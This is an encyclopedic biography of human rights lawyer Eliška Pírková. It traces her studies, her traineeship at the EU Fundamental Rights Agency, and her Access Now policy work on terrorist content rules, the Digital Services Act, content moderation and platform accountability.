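# Eliška Pírková: her career in human rights law and at Access Now

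## Education and early work in human rights, to 2019

Eliška Pírková is a human rights lawyer who worked in Brussels for Access Now, an international non-governmental organisation that campaigns for the digital rights of people at risk. She joined in about 2019 as a policy analyst for Europe and later led its work on freedom of expression worldwide. According to a conference biography, POINT's *Eliška Pírková*, she also served as an independent expert on Council of Europe committees, including one on hate speech and one on generative AI. Her career is of interest mainly because it coincided with the EU's move, from 2018, to turn its voluntary arrangements with internet companies into binding law. She worked on those rules first as a trainee inside an EU agency and then at Access Now, which lobbied over them.

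### Who decides what stays online

Digital rights are rights such as privacy and free expression as they apply to people who use the internet. Access Now's archived staff profile, *Eliška Pírková*, lists her areas of digital rights work as freedom of expression, content governance and platform accountability. Content governance means the laws, company rules and technical systems that decide what users can post and see online.

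For example, suppose a reporter uploads footage of a bombing to a video-sharing site. The group behind the attack filmed it, and the reporter has added commentary explaining who they are. Police tell the site to take the video down as terrorist propaganda. A moderator then has to decide whether it is illegal and whether it breaks the site's rules. An automatic filter may already have blocked it because it matches copies the group posted elsewhere.

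The moderator's decision will depend a good deal on intermediary liability, the legal responsibility of a platform or host for what its users post. If a court can fine the site for leaving an illegal clip online, but nobody can penalise it for deleting a lawful one, deletion is safer for the site. The reporter then loses the footage without having broken any law. But a site with no liability has little legal reason to act against clips that do incite violence.

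The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) and Terrorist Content Regulation were not yet law when Pírková trained. The DSA is a regulation that sets duties for online platforms. The European Commission proposed it in December 2020, and it has been in force since November 2022. The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA) describes the Terrorist Content Regulation, which deals only with terrorist material, as a complement to the DSA, which covers illegal content more broadly.

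### Groningen, Venice and Helsinki

The fullest account of her studies is on the University of Helsinki's *Coordinators* page, which introduced the organisers of a doctoral course. She took an LL.M., a postgraduate law degree, in the European Law department at the University of Groningen in the Netherlands, and also graduated from the European Master's Programme in Human Rights and Democratisation. Her biographies do not name the law degree that would normally come before an LL.M., or the university that awarded it. She is presumably Czech, since Elevate's *Eliška Pírková*, a festival biography, has "cz" beside her name.

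The European Master's is a twelve-month course based in a former monastery on the Lido in Venice. It is open to graduates with at least 180 European credits (about three years of full-time study) in a relevant field. Global Campus of Human Rights' *European Master's Programme in Human Rights and Democratisation (EMA)* describes it as the oldest programme of its kind in Europe, spanning several disciplines and universities. Lecturers from the partner universities teach the first semester in Venice, and students spend the second at those universities. According to Global Campus of Human Rights' history *20 years of EMA*, the founders agreed on a joint curriculum and a common grading system.

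Pírková worked on minority rights early in her career. A biography for a 2020 conference, on Chaos Computer Club's *Speaker* page, lists research and other work on the subject at several institutions. It names the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation in Strasbourg that is separate from the EU, and the European Centre for Minority Issues in Kosovo, which had offices in Pristina and northern Mitrovica. ECMI Kosovo (2013) said that it supported the government bodies that deal with the country's communities and helped civil society groups and officials work together. Her biographies give no dates or job titles for either post. The Helsinki page, from about 2014, already mentions earlier work for NGOs and international organisations on human rights and the rule of law, so she may well have held both posts before her time in Finland.

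On 19 December 2013, the Finnish Ministry of the Interior published *Ihmiskaupan uhrien auttamista koskeva eurooppalainen lainsäädäntövertailu* (a European comparison of laws on assistance to trafficking victims), which examined twelve countries. It was written by Jarna Petman, Ukri Soirila, Daniela Åkers and Pírková, all researchers at the University of Helsinki's Erik Castrén Institute. It is the one publication from these years that names Pírková as a contributor. The ministry had set up a working group in February 2012 to review Finland's rules, and it wanted to know how other states had interpreted the same European obligations.

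The researchers used the literature and interviews with lawyers, legal advisers and staff of support organisations. For each legal system, they asked whether the state has a specific law on helping victims, who provides housing and health care, who can decide that somebody is a victim and on what criteria, and what residence permits follow from that decision.

They found that in most countries anyone could flag a presumed victim on suspicion alone. The police usually then identified a possible victim, and a prosecutor most often made the formal finding. Seven of the twelve countries had these three stages, and a person gained certain rights at the second. The state paid for most of the help for victims in every country. NGOs delivered it in most countries, though the Nordic states and municipalities did more of the work themselves. The reflection period, the time a victim has to recover and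 decide whether to cooperate with the authorities, ranged from 30 days to a year.

Petman and colleagues asked who may put a person into a legal category, on what evidence, and what the person can claim as a result. Although their work had little to do with social media, much the same questions arise when an official classifies a post as terrorist content.

At Helsinki, Pírková also belonged to an international research project, Law and the Other in Post-Multicultural Europe. Its members examined the claim that Europe had entered a "post-multicultural" era, and what that would mean for citizens and for people whom society treats as outsiders. The University of Helsinki's *Law and the Other in Post-Multicultural Europe* lists migration, the accommodation of ethnic, religious and gender minorities, xenophobia, racism and hate speech among the team's topics. According to the 2020 conference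 biography, she was a legal researcher in Helsinki on an international project with public funding from the Academy of Finland. This is almost certainly the same project, though neither biography explicitly connects the two.

She was a doctoral candidate at the university at the same time. With Marta Maroni, a fellow candidate who researched internet access and fundamental rights, she coordinated a course for doctoral students in Florence on 2–4 December 2014. The University of Helsinki and the European University Institute ran the course jointly. According to the University of Helsinki's *Doctoral Training Course, 2-4 December 2014, on Human Rights and Constitutional Law*, the students presented papers for informal group discussion and senior scholars gave lectures.

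### The traineeship at the Fundamental Rights Agency

Pírková's last post before Access Now was a traineeship at FRA, the Vienna agency that advises EU institutions and member states on fundamental rights. According to her Chaos Computer Club biography, she "researched and co-drafted policy papers" there on online terrorist content, AI's impact on fundamental rights, and public authorities' use of face recognition. The biography gives no dates or titles. FRA published on all three subjects in 2019 under its own name, so the papers are good evidence of what her colleagues were arguing but don't reliably show what she wrote herself.

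The paper on terrorist content is the most closely connected to her later career. The Commission had proposed its regulation on 12 September 2018, and on 6 February 2019 the European Parliament asked FRA for an opinion on its effect on fundamental rights. FRA's reply, *Proposal for a Regulation on preventing the dissemination of terrorist content online* (2019), is dated 12 February. It contains eleven opinions, many of which include replacement wording for the law.

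FRA objected first to the draft's definition of terrorist content, which borrowed from the EU's 2017 directive on terrorist offences but went further, for instance by covering material that encouraged a "contribution" to such offences. The draft also applied to anything available to "third parties", which could include emails, private messages and cloud storage. FRA wanted the law to cover only content that was manifestly terrorist and that its author had made public.

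Under the draft, a national authority could issue a removal order requiring a host to take down an item within one hour. No judge had to review the order first, and neither the host nor the user had an effective way to contest it before the removal. FRA preferred that only an independent judicial authority issue such orders. Otherwise, it wanted a judicial authority to review each order within 24 hours and the host to restore the content at once if the order did not stand. FRA also proposed replacing the one-hour deadline with 24 hours, with less time only where the authority stated that the content posed an imminent threat. It argued that the one-hour deadline would burden small companies most and could lead hosts to process orders automatically, further harming users' freedom of expression.

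Several of FRA's proposals would have mattered to the reporter with the bombing footage. The draft's preamble acknowledged journalism and research, but its articles did not require authorities to exempt them. FRA suggested a clause excluding content shared for educational, journalistic, artistic or research purposes. It also wanted users to be able to get a copy of the order and information on how to challenge it in court. If the order came from another member state, FRA wanted the courts in the host's own country to be able to hear the challenge.

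The opinion also criticised "referrals", a softer measure in the draft under which an authority passes a post to a company and leaves the company to judge it against its own terms of service. FRA thought the Commission had not shown why referrals were necessary in addition to binding orders. It also worried about liability, because referrals made it unclear who was responsible for assessing a post. Since hosts also faced penalties under the draft, this uncertainty gave them a strong reason to delete posts when in doubt.

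FRA had been working on AI since 2017. It held an expert meeting in February 2018 and published a paper on discrimination by algorithms that May, according to its project page, *Artificial intelligence, big data and fundamental rights*. A second paper, *Data quality and artificial intelligence*, followed on 11 June 2019. It argues that a machine-learning system can only be as good as the data behind it. FRA observed that everyone in the policy debate called for high-quality data, but often without specifying what that meant. FRA's starting point was that all data collections contain errors, so anyone who uses such a system needs to know where the data came from and what its shortcomings are.

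FRA's *Facial recognition technology* (2019) covered a third, narrower subject, the live use of facial recognition by police and border authorities. The software measures the features of faces in camera footage and compares them with a database such as a watchlist. FRA staff carried out eleven interviews between March and May 2019, in countries including Germany, France and the United Kingdom. They found that few police forces in Europe were using the technology live, but many were preparing to. British police had tried it on street cameras, and Hungary planned a network of 35,000 cameras that could support it. Sweden's data protection authority had just allowed police to check camera footage against a watchlist of more than 40,000 pictures.

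Critics complained most often about errors, and FRA agreed that these were serious, since facial recognition systems made more mistakes with women and people of colour. But many of FRA's concerns would apply even to a system that made no mistakes. People can hardly avoid showing their faces in public, and they cannot change them. Those who do not know that a camera has checked them against a list cannot contest the result. Others may stay away from a demonstration because they expect the police to identify them there. FRA could cite only one court judgment on these issues, from the United Kingdom, and it was not yet final. FRA published the paper on its website on 27 November 2019, by which time Pírková may already have moved to Brussels.

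### The Vienna fellowship and the dissertation

She stayed involved in research after the traineeship. Her 2020 biography lists her as a research fellow at the Vienna University of Economics and Business's Privacy and Sustainable Computing Lab while she was already at Access Now. Ben Wagner, a scholar of technology policy and human rights, directed the lab, according to a profile from the Complexity Science Hub. Her biographies do not mention when the fellowship began or what she worked on there.

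Pirková's dissertation changed subject as she worked on it. In about 2014, according to the University of Helsinki, it concerned freedom of expression in cyberspace, racist hate speech online and the protection of minorities, which fit with the Law and the Other project. By 2020 the description no longer mentioned minorities, and the topics were freedom of expression on the internet, online content regulation and the liability of intermediaries, the companies that host speech. Her work at FRA on removal orders may have contributed to this shift, though it could also have come earlier.

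It is doubtful that she finished her doctorate. Unsound's *Eliška Pírková*, a biography dating from after she became Access Now's global lead on freedom of expression, describes her as still working on the dissertation and names no university. The archived Access Now profile, which is later, calls her a human rights lawyer "by education and training" and does not mention a doctorate.

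## Europe Policy Analyst in Brussels, 2019 to 2020

By September 2019 Pírková was writing for Access Now as its Europe Policy Analyst. The earliest item on her archived Access Now profile is a post from 23 September, *No summer break for free expression in Europe*, about three disputes involving Facebook in Austria, Poland and Germany.

### Facebook, Google and "online harms"

The Austrian dispute began in 2016, when a Facebook user shared an article about Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, a Green politician, and called her a "lousy traitor" and a "corrupt oaf". A Vienna court ordered Facebook to block the post, identical comments, and "equivalent" comments that made the same point in other words. An appeal court dropped the equivalent comments from the order. Facebook could find them only by monitoring all its users, and EU law forbids states from imposing a general duty to monitor.

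Austria's Supreme Court then asked the EU Court of Justice how far such an order could go. In June 2019 the EU court's Advocate General said in a non-binding opinion that a national court could make Facebook search every user's posts for identical wording, but could require it to remove equivalent posts only from the original user's account.

Pírková objected that people repost an insult for many reasons, including journalism, satire and academic work, and that a filter cannot distinguish between them. She also found it odd that the Austrian court had treated abuse of a well-known politician as clearly unlawful, since political speech usually receives stronger protection. On 3 October the Court of Justice went further than its Advocate General by allowing orders against equivalent posts by any user, provided that the host did not have to assess them independently. It also did not rule out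 orders with worldwide effect.

In Poland, Facebook had deleted pages and groups belonging to SIN, an organisation that teaches people about the harm drugs do and helps those who use them. A Warsaw court issued an interim injunction in July 2019. Until the case ended, Facebook could not remove any more of SIN's pages and had to store the deleted ones so it could restore them. Pírková thought Facebook's software had probably mistaken drug education for drug promotion, but admitted this was speculation, because Facebook did not publish how its moderation worked.

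In the German case, the Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook two million euros for under-reporting complaints about illegal content. The Network Enforcement Act, or NetzDG, required large social networks to report on these complaints every six months. Facebook first checked each complaint against its own Community Standards. If the post broke them, Facebook deleted it worldwide and left the complaint out of the German figures. Pírková shared the common criticism that NetzDG endangered free expression, but she supported its reporting duties and wanted them to be stricter.

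The day after her post appeared, the Court of Justice issued two judgments on the "right to be forgotten", which lets people ask a search engine to hide certain links from the results for their name, although the linked pages stay online (Data Protection Report, 2019). Her profile lists Access Now's response, *EU Court decides on two major "right to be forgotten" cases*. In one case, four people had asked Google to hide links, including links to a satirical photomontage of a local politician and a report of a conviction for sexually assaulting minors. The court told search engines to weigh each person's privacy against the public's interest in the information. Access Now objected that this left a private company to decide what the public needs to know.

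In the other case, the French data protection authority, CNIL, had fined Google 100,000 euros for refusing to hide links worldwide. The court held that EU law required removal only from the European versions of the search engine. ARTICLE 19, on its *Europe & Central Asia* news page, called this a victory for global freedom of expression. Access Now was more cautious, because the court had also said that EU lawmakers could extend the duty beyond Europe. CNIL's *Right to be forgotten* supports that caution, because the regulator concluded that it could still order worldwide removal where a case justified it.

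Pírková then wrote about national laws with Chloé Berthélémy of European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, in EDRi's *Content regulation* (2019). The British government had proposed a "duty of care" that would make companies responsible for a range of "online harms", some of them lawful, such as disinformation. Pírková and Berthélémy considered the term too vague to justify limits on speech. They also criticised France's Avia bill, which gave platforms 24 hours to remove manifestly illegal content after a complaint, but they liked that it included appeal procedures and told the regulator to look for excessive removals. France's Constitutional Council struck down the 24-hour duty in June 2020.

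### The Terrorist Content Regulation

Pírková knew the draft Terrorist Content Regulation from her traineeship at FRA. The Commission's draft included the one-hour removal orders and the referrals that FRA had criticised, and would also have required hosts to take "proactive measures", including automated tools, to find terrorist material themselves. ARTICLE 19 (2020) warned that the draft's wording covered cloud infrastructure and private communications as well as social media. In *The right way to regulate digital harms*, published in The Jordan Times, David Kaye, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, and Jason Pielemeier shared FRA's concern about smaller companies and applied it to filters as well as the one-hour deadline.

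The Commission argued that terrorist content does most harm in the first hours after it appears, and that hosts needed clear duties to detect and remove it quickly. The attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019 strengthened that argument. The killer broadcast it live on Facebook, and within 24 hours people tried to upload versions of the video 1.5 million times. Facebook blocked 1.2 million of those attempts before the video went online.

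These figures come from *Misguided "solution" to terrorist content will have bad consequences for our rights* (2020), an op-ed that Pírková wrote a year later with Eva Simon of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe. Pírková and Simon accepted that platforms could not cope with such numbers without automation, but objected to how little anyone outside the companies knew about it. Facebook, YouTube, Twitter and others shared a database of hashes, or digital fingerprints, of known terrorist images and videos. Software can block any upload that matches one, whether it comes from a supporter of the attackers, a journalist or a human rights group collecting evidence. Nobody outside the companies could check how they chose the material or how often they blocked lawful posts.

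Pírková and Simon also opposed cross-border removal orders, which would let an authority in any member state have content removed across the EU. They argued that member states had no common view of what a terrorist group is. That goes too far, since the EU keeps a joint sanctions list of such groups, but national governments do apply the label to groups that are not on the list. They feared that these orders, together with automated tools, would lead to mass removals across Europe and narrow the range of information available to people.

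By then, Parliament had tried to soften the law. Access Now said Parliament's vote of 17 April 2019 removed the worst threats to free expression, but it doubted that the law was needed at all. Parliament, the Commission and the member states then negotiated a final text, and by October 2020 Access Now feared that Parliament's changes were disappearing. Access Now's *Terrorist Content Regulation*, which EDRi helped prepare, made seven demands about a draft from Germany, which was chairing the member states' talks. The draft extended the deadline to 12 hours, which Access Now still considered too short for a small company without staff on constant watch. It kept referrals, and its exemption for journalism protected established publishers but not bloggers or civil society groups. It also kept cross-border orders, which Access Now warned would let governments with weak rule-of-law protections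 decide what stays online across the EU.

The law that the EU adopted in April 2021 restored the one-hour deadline and kept cross-border orders. It also allowed states to let administrative or police authorities issue orders without involving a judge first. Its binding rules no longer included referrals, and authorities cannot require a host to use automated tools. The exemption depends on the purpose of the material, so it can protect a blogger as well as a newspaper. An authority in the host's own country can review a foreign order within 72 hours, but by then the content will normally have been offline for days.

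Pírková opposed the law to the end. In March 2021 Access Now and 60 other organisations urged Parliament to reject it, and she said it would endanger journalism and artistic freedom "while missing its mark". In their letter, which Human Rights Watch (2021) published, the coalition nevertheless credited Parliament's negotiators with improvements. The campaigners had won much of what they asked for, at least on filters and referrals.

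### The 26 recommendations

On 3 March 2020 Access Now published *26 recommendations on content governance*, a guide by Pírková and Javier Pallero that set out what the organisation wanted in place of such laws. Access Now's policy team helped them write it, and they thanked several outside experts, including Ben Wagner, the director of the Vienna lab where Pírková was a fellow. They had evidence from Access Now's Digital Security Helpline, which assists activists and journalists. About 311 of its cases in 2019, a fifth of the total, involved content moderation. Some people wanted help recovering wrongly deleted posts, while others could not get a platform to remove death threats or impersonations.

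Pírková and Pallero divided content governance by who makes the rules. Thirteen of their recommendations dealt with state regulation, meaning binding law. Ten dealt with self-regulation, in which a platform writes and enforces its own terms, and three with co-regulation, in which governments and companies act together, often through a voluntary code. Pírková and Pallero were open to co-regulation in principle but disliked the EU's versions, such as its code of conduct on hate speech. Under these arrangements, officials could press companies to remove more content by threatening legislation, and the public had little chance to see what the two sides had agreed.

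On intermediary liability, they looked for a position between US law and strict liability. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act protects platforms from liability for most of what users post, which in their view left some victims with no remedy. Strict liability, where a host is liable even for illegal posts it doesn't know about, would push platforms to police all their users. They recommended that a host stay protected until it has "actual knowledge" of illegal content, and that in most cases only an order from a court or an independent authority should count. A private complaint would be enough only for manifestly illegal content, such as images of child sexual abuse, which a host can recognise without legal analysis.

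They also wanted different procedures for different kinds of complaint. If a restaurant owner complained that a customer's post was defamatory, the platform would forward the complaint and give the customer a week to respond before blocking the post. For a copyright complaint, the platform would only pass on the notice, and the user would either remove the material or contest the claim. Either side could go to court. The delay protects an honest customer, but it also leaves a false accusation up for a week while the restaurant loses business.

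Pírková and Pallero also recommended that the law impose no duty to monitor users, even for one specific item. They argued that a specific duty soon becomes a general one, because software has to scan everything people upload to find every copy of a single video. The Austrian order against Facebook raised the same problem. They would allow automated removal only for manifestly illegal material whose meaning does not depend on context, and only if human review is available, so a reporter's footage of a bombing would not qualify.

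The advice to companies is less technical. Platforms should tell users which rule they broke, let them ask for a person to review the decision, restore what was removed by mistake, and ban users only as a last resort. If Facebook had worked this way, SIN would have known why its pages were removed and might not have needed to go to court.

The most doubtful part of the guide is its reliance on judges and independent authorities. Pírková and Pallero acknowledged that governments often lack the resources to decide quickly, and large platforms receive far more complaints than ordinary courts could hear.

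### Misinformation during the pandemic

Seven weeks later, *Fighting misinformation and defending free expression during COVID-19* (Pírková, 2020) applied similar principles to governments' handling of the pandemic. Its Spanish edition, Access Now's *Recomendaciones para los estados para combatir la desinformación* (2020), defines disinformation as false statements made by people who know, or should know, that they are false. Misinformation is also false, but the person sharing it believes it. Pírková argued that states should not punish anyone for sharing misinformation unless it directly relates to incitement to hatred or violence.

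She gave examples from several continents. Hungary introduced prison terms of up to five years for obstructing measures against the virus or spreading false information that might hinder the response. Its authorities also refused to publish where infections were occurring, which made rumours harder to check. South Africa made it a crime to publish deceptive statements about the government's measures. Legislators in Paraguay proposed fines even for people who had not meant to mislead anyone, but later withdrew the bill. A local organisation in Venezuela reported that the authorities had detained at least 18 people who had criticised the state's response on social media.

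Pírková accepted that a state may restrict speech in an emergency, as long as the restriction is lawful, necessary and temporary. But she wanted governments to rely mainly on publishing better information themselves, by releasing detailed infection figures, explaining their testing methods, and communicating in minority, indigenous and sign languages. She praised South Korea for regularly publishing data, but criticised it for violating infected people's privacy by publishing detailed location data about them. The paper also covered hate speech against groups blamed for the virus. Access Now said in its announcement that false claims had fed this hostility.

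### The first draft of the Digital Services Act

While it was still fighting the terrorist content law, Access Now was trying to influence the DSA before the Commission published its proposal. On 15 October 2020 it released three position papers, which it introduced in *How the Digital Services Act could hack Big Tech's human rights problem*. The first dealt with liability and procedures for illegal content. The second dealt with lawful but potentially harmful content that platforms' recommendation systems spread widely. Access Now asked for more openness about how these systems work, rather than a requirement that companies delete such content. The third proposed a network of national regulators with a new European regulator to oversee platforms.

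Her profile also lists a November 2020 op-ed in European Business Review, *The fundamental rights concerns at the heart of new EU online content rules*. It criticised the EU's separate proposals on terrorist content and child abuse material. In its summary of the op-ed, Access Now asked why the Commission was undermining its own plan for one consistent set of rules.

The Commission proposed the DSA on 15 December 2020, together with the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the most powerful platforms. Later that month Pírková discussed both with Christoph Schmon of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights organisation, at rC3, the Chaos Computer Club's online congress. They agreed that the Commission had listened to campaigners. The proposal kept the ban on general monitoring and the rule that hosts are liable only once they know about illegal content.

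One of Pírková's biggest disappointments was that platforms would still decide whether a post was illegal. She conceded that sending these decisions to courts would be expensive, but she had hoped for more public scrutiny. She welcomed a common EU procedure for complaints, but it treated all types of content alike and gave users no right to hear about a complaint and answer it before the platform acted. The guide had recommended different procedures for different types of content and a right of reply.

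Pírková and Schmon differed slightly over a clause meant to protect platforms that voluntarily search for illegal content. Under the existing law, a company that searched its own service might learn of illegal posts and become liable for them, which gave it a reason to delete anything doubtful. Under the new clause, a company would not lose its protection from liability just for searching. Pírková expected this to reduce wrongful removals. Schmon was less certain how platforms would use the clause, since the new complaints system would make them aware of illegal content anyway.

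Schmon connected the DSA to a longer dispute over filters. He argued that the EU's 2019 copyright directive had made automatic blocking seem a sensible way to deal with other kinds of content, and that Germany, France and Austria had passed or drafted laws that could serve as models for the whole EU. He told the audience that negotiators had removed compulsory filters from the terrorist content law but kept a 24-hour deadline. He was right about the filters, but the adopted law's deadline is one hour.

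Schmon's main proposal was interoperability, which would let people on a small network exchange messages with friends on Facebook without a Facebook account. Users could then leave a platform whose privacy or moderation they disliked without losing touch with anyone. The Digital Markets Act proposal offered data portability instead, so a user could send data to another service but would still need an account on each. A listener asked whether connected networks would make harassment harder to control. Schmon thought they would help control it, because people could choose a service with better moderation, though he worried that companies might exploit the data passing between services.

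Pírková was more concerned with advertising and recommendation systems. Parliament had called for the EU to phase out targeted advertising and eventually ban it, but the Commission proposed only transparency. She considered transparency necessary but not enough, because users who learn why they see something may still be unable to change it. She told a listener that campaigners should seek amendments. Access Now was still working out its exact wording, but it would support a ban on advertising based on people's behaviour and on tracking them from site to site. She expected this to be one of the main battles over the law.

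## Global freedom-of-expression lead, 2021 to 2025

Pírková became Access Now's global lead on freedom of expression between May and October 2021. On 5 May, Access Now's *Facebook Oversight Board* (2021) listed her only as Europe Policy Analyst, as did an Access Now release on the DSA that probably dates from September. By 21 October, Access Now was calling her "Europe Policy Analyst and Global Freedom of Expression Lead". She had both titles until at least April 2022. By March 2023, when she spoke at the Elevate festival, she was a Senior Policy Analyst and still had the global role.

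Her biographies do not explain how the new role differed from her previous one. She stayed on Access Now's European team, and most of her work still concerned EU law. But she now also dealt with UN guidelines, platforms' conduct during wars, and the effect of European laws on people outside Europe.

The May 2021 release was about Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump's account that January, after his supporters attacked the US Capitol. Facebook's Oversight Board, which the company set up to review its moderation decisions, upheld the suspension but objected that it had no end date. Access Now agreed that incitement to violence can justify such a measure as a last resort. Pírková was unsure whether even Trump's long record of spreading disinformation could justify an indefinite ban. Access Now also complained that Facebook had refused to tell the Board how its algorithms and design might have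 amplified Trump's posts.

### The final text of the DSA

In May 2021, Access Now published its proposed amendments to the DSA (Access Now, 2021). That month, organisations from around the world formed the DSA Human Rights Alliance, which had 27 members by April 2022 (DSA Human Rights Alliance, 2022). Many worked outside the EU and had seen governments use badly designed laws against dissidents. They worried that other countries would copy whatever the EU adopted. Access Now said Germany's NetzDG had served as a model for legislation in Ethiopia, Nigeria, India and Singapore. Pírková warned of "a wave of dangerous copycat legislation" if the EU got the DSA wrong. A better European law might not prevent this, because a government can copy the duties to remove content and leave out the safeguards.

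On 21 October 2021 the Alliance asked the EU not to overburden small providers or require platforms to use automated moderation. It wanted mandatory human rights impact assessments to be the main way to address "systemic risks". These are harms that can come from how a large platform works or is used, such as the spread of illegal content or damage to elections, public health or fundamental rights. Two weeks earlier, Pirkova, Simon and Berthélémy (2021) had warned that the DSA could repeat the mistakes of the Terrorist Content Regulation.

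Parliament and the member states had already adopted their negotiating positions when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The EU banned the Russian state outlets Russia Today and Sputnik, and the Commission then proposed adding a "crisis response mechanism" to the DSA, according to DSA Observatory's *The DSA's crisis approach*. Under this mechanism, the Commission could declare a crisis on its own and order the largest platforms to take measures against it.

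In EDRi's *Public statement on new crisis response mechanism and other last minute additions* (2022), 38 organisations, including Access Now, opposed the clause. The draft's definition of a crisis included pandemics, terrorism and "emerging conflicts". The coalition pointed out that Covid-19 was in its third year, so emergency restrictions could last a very long time. It wanted an early expiry date, parliamentary scrutiny, and regular court review of whether the measures were still necessary. It also doubted that the Commission needed the power at all, because large platforms could usually see a crisis coming and respond under their own terms of service.

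The coalition also objected that a few negotiators were adding the clause behind closed doors, which would leave the other 700 or so members of Parliament to accept it or reject the entire law. In Access Now's *Civil society to EU*, Pírková supported asking influential platforms to act in emergencies, but she said the Commission's new power needed checks because human rights abuses peak during a declared state of emergency.

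The negotiators reached a deal on 22 April. The Commission could act only if a board of national regulators recommended it, and the measures would expire after three months. The campaigners had won a time limit and ended the Commission's sole control, but no court would have to approve the measures first. Access Now still called the mechanism "incredibly alarming" in *EU's political deal on the Digital Services Act*.

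Pírková thought the deal as a whole "puts people first", though she regretted that it lacked clear safeguards for encrypted messages. The negotiators had dropped a proposal to make search engines remove illegal content and websites from their results. They had also dropped one to make people register a mobile phone number before uploading pornography. She had expected advertising to be one of the main battles. The negotiators banned the use of sensitive personal data to target adverts, which was much narrower than the ban on behavioural advertising that Access Now had wanted.

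### Fundamental rights impact assessments

The DSA's strictest duties apply to very large online platforms and search engines, those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. From late August 2023 the first of them had to assess their systemic risks at least once a year, including risks to fundamental rights, but the law did not specify how. On 18 September Access Now and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) proposed a method in *Towards Meaningful Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments Under the DSA* (2023). Pírková drafted it with Marlena Wisniak and Karolina Iwańska of ECNL, and they showed parts of the draft to Google, Meta, TikTok, Wikimedia and Discord for comment.

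A fundamental rights impact assessment is a structured check of how a service or system may harm people's rights and how to prevent that harm. Pírková, Wisniak and Iwańska feared that platforms would treat it as a "tick box" exercise, so they listed six things every assessment should contain.

Suppose a video-sharing site has to assess the filter that blocked the reporter's footage of a bombing. The site would first describe its systems and how they fit together, including whether the filter detects copies of known videos or predicts which new ones are illegal. It would then explain what it measures, on what scale, and how it weighs competing interests. Next it would list all the actual and foreseeable harms it can identify, using the six chapters of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights (dignity, freedoms, equality, solidarity, citizens' rights and justice). The reporter's lost footage would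 come under freedoms. If the filter made more mistakes in Arabic than in French, the site would list that under equality.

From this long list, the site would choose the most severe and most likely harms and explain its choice. It would then examine each in depth, assessing how many people it affects, including people who don't use the site, and whether the site can repair the damage. It would also consider whether a less intrusive measure would achieve the same purpose, such as having a moderator look at a video before the filter blocks it. Finally, the site would set out what it will change. It would have to stop any practice that no change could make compatible with the Charter.

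Since a platform cannot study everything at once, Pírková and her colleagues suggested prioritizing conflict zones, upcoming elections, vulnerable groups, and automated systems that block speech before publication. They also wanted platforms to examine their safety measures, citing TikTok, which had reduced the reach of posts by disabled people, allegedly to protect them from bullying. Assessments, they argued, should cover people without accounts too, because incitement on a platform can endanger members of a minority, such as Roma people, who don't use it.

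Pírková and her colleagues argued that a platform should carry out an extra assessment after an important change, such as a new owner, new content rules or the outbreak of a war. The DSA already required platforms to publish a report on the results, but gave them up to three months after receiving their auditors' report to do so. Pírková and her colleagues wanted civil society groups to see the full assessment before the audit, in confidence if necessary, so that the groups could point out harms it had missed. They also argued that platforms should not be able to cite trade secrets to hide the structure of their services from auditors or the Commission.

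The second half of the paper presents hypotheses about automated moderation, each followed by questions for the Commission to ask. One hypothesis is that upload filters violate users' rights because they restrain speech before publication. Its questions are what a platform's filter is for, which alternatives the platform considered, and why it rejected them. Another hypothesis is that too little human review makes a system's mistakes worse. Its questions are what percentage of automated decisions people later reverse, and how accuracy varies between demographic groups.

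Pírková and her colleagues called these questions "benchmarks", but almost none sets a minimum standard. For example, they would have the Commission ask what level of accuracy a platform accepts, but they don't suggest what level would be too low. A single figure would be hard to justify, since a mistake about a news video is different from a mistake about spam. But without one, a platform could answer every question fully and leave its filter unchanged, unless the Commission was prepared to judge the answers.

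### The letters to Thierry Breton

Thierry Breton, the EU's internal market commissioner, was the public face of DSA enforcement. His dispute with Access Now began in July 2023, a few weeks before the DSA's duties took effect for the first platforms. During riots in France, President Emmanuel Macron had raised the possibility of blocking social media. Breton then told a radio station on 10 July that platforms would have to remove hateful content "immediately" or face sanctions and a ban from operating "on our territory", the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) reported.

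On 26 July Access Now and 65 other organisations asked Breton to confirm that the DSA did not allow this. Mozilla, one of the signatories, counted 66 others. The coalition accepted that the law allowed temporary restrictions on a platform as a last resort after repeated violations, but said that an independent court would have to order them and that those affected should get advance notice. It also criticised a French bill that would set a 24-hour deadline for removing content and require web browsers to block certain sites. In Access Now's *DSA is not a censorship tool* (2023), Pírková said that even suggesting the DSA could serve to suppress people's rights was "misleading and dangerous".

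Breton replied the next day that Europe opposed arbitrary blocking, and that the usual penalty for breaking the DSA was a fine of up to 6 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. In the most serious cases, such as a systemic failure to stop infringements linked to calls for violence, the Commission could ask national regulators to seek a temporary suspension. Judges would then decide whether people's lives or safety were at risk.

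Access Now published the reply as *Civil society gets its confirmation from EU Commissioner* (2023), with "no internet shutdowns under DSA" in the subtitle. This overstated Breton's position, because he still thought a judge could suspend a platform. But he had stated in writing that courts would have the final say, which was the coalition's main legal point. On 1 August Access Now (2023) thanked him for addressing most of its concerns and asked for a meeting about enforcement.

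The next disagreement followed Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023 and the start of the war in Gaza. Breton wrote public letters to X, Meta, TikTok and YouTube about illegal content and disinformation, and demanded a response within 24 hours. On 17 October, Access Now, ARTICLE 19 and their partners objected in the *Civil society open letter to Commissioner Breton* (2023). Access Now counted 30 signatories, but ARTICLE 19's published copy lists 28. The signatories included EDRi, EFF, ECNL, AlgorithmWatch, the Mozilla Foundation and 7amleh, a Palestinian digital rights group.

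The coalition supported investigating the platforms, X in particular, but thought Breton had misread the DSA. He had treated disinformation like illegal content, although much of it is lawful and the DSA deals with it mainly through risk assessments and transparency. The DSA sets no 24-hour deadline for removing posts or for answering him. Platforms must promptly tell the authorities about suspected crimes that threaten people's lives or safety, but the law sets no fixed time for that either. Breton had also told platforms to enforce their own policies "consistently and diligently", which the DSA does not require in those terms. The coalition feared that this would encourage platforms to delete lawful posts, because company rules often ban more than the law does.

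Access Now and its partners were especially worried about losing evidence of atrocities. In Access Now's *When tackling illegal online content related to conflict in Gaza*, Pírková warned that "prioritising speed over due diligence" could distort accurate information about events in Gaza and Israel.

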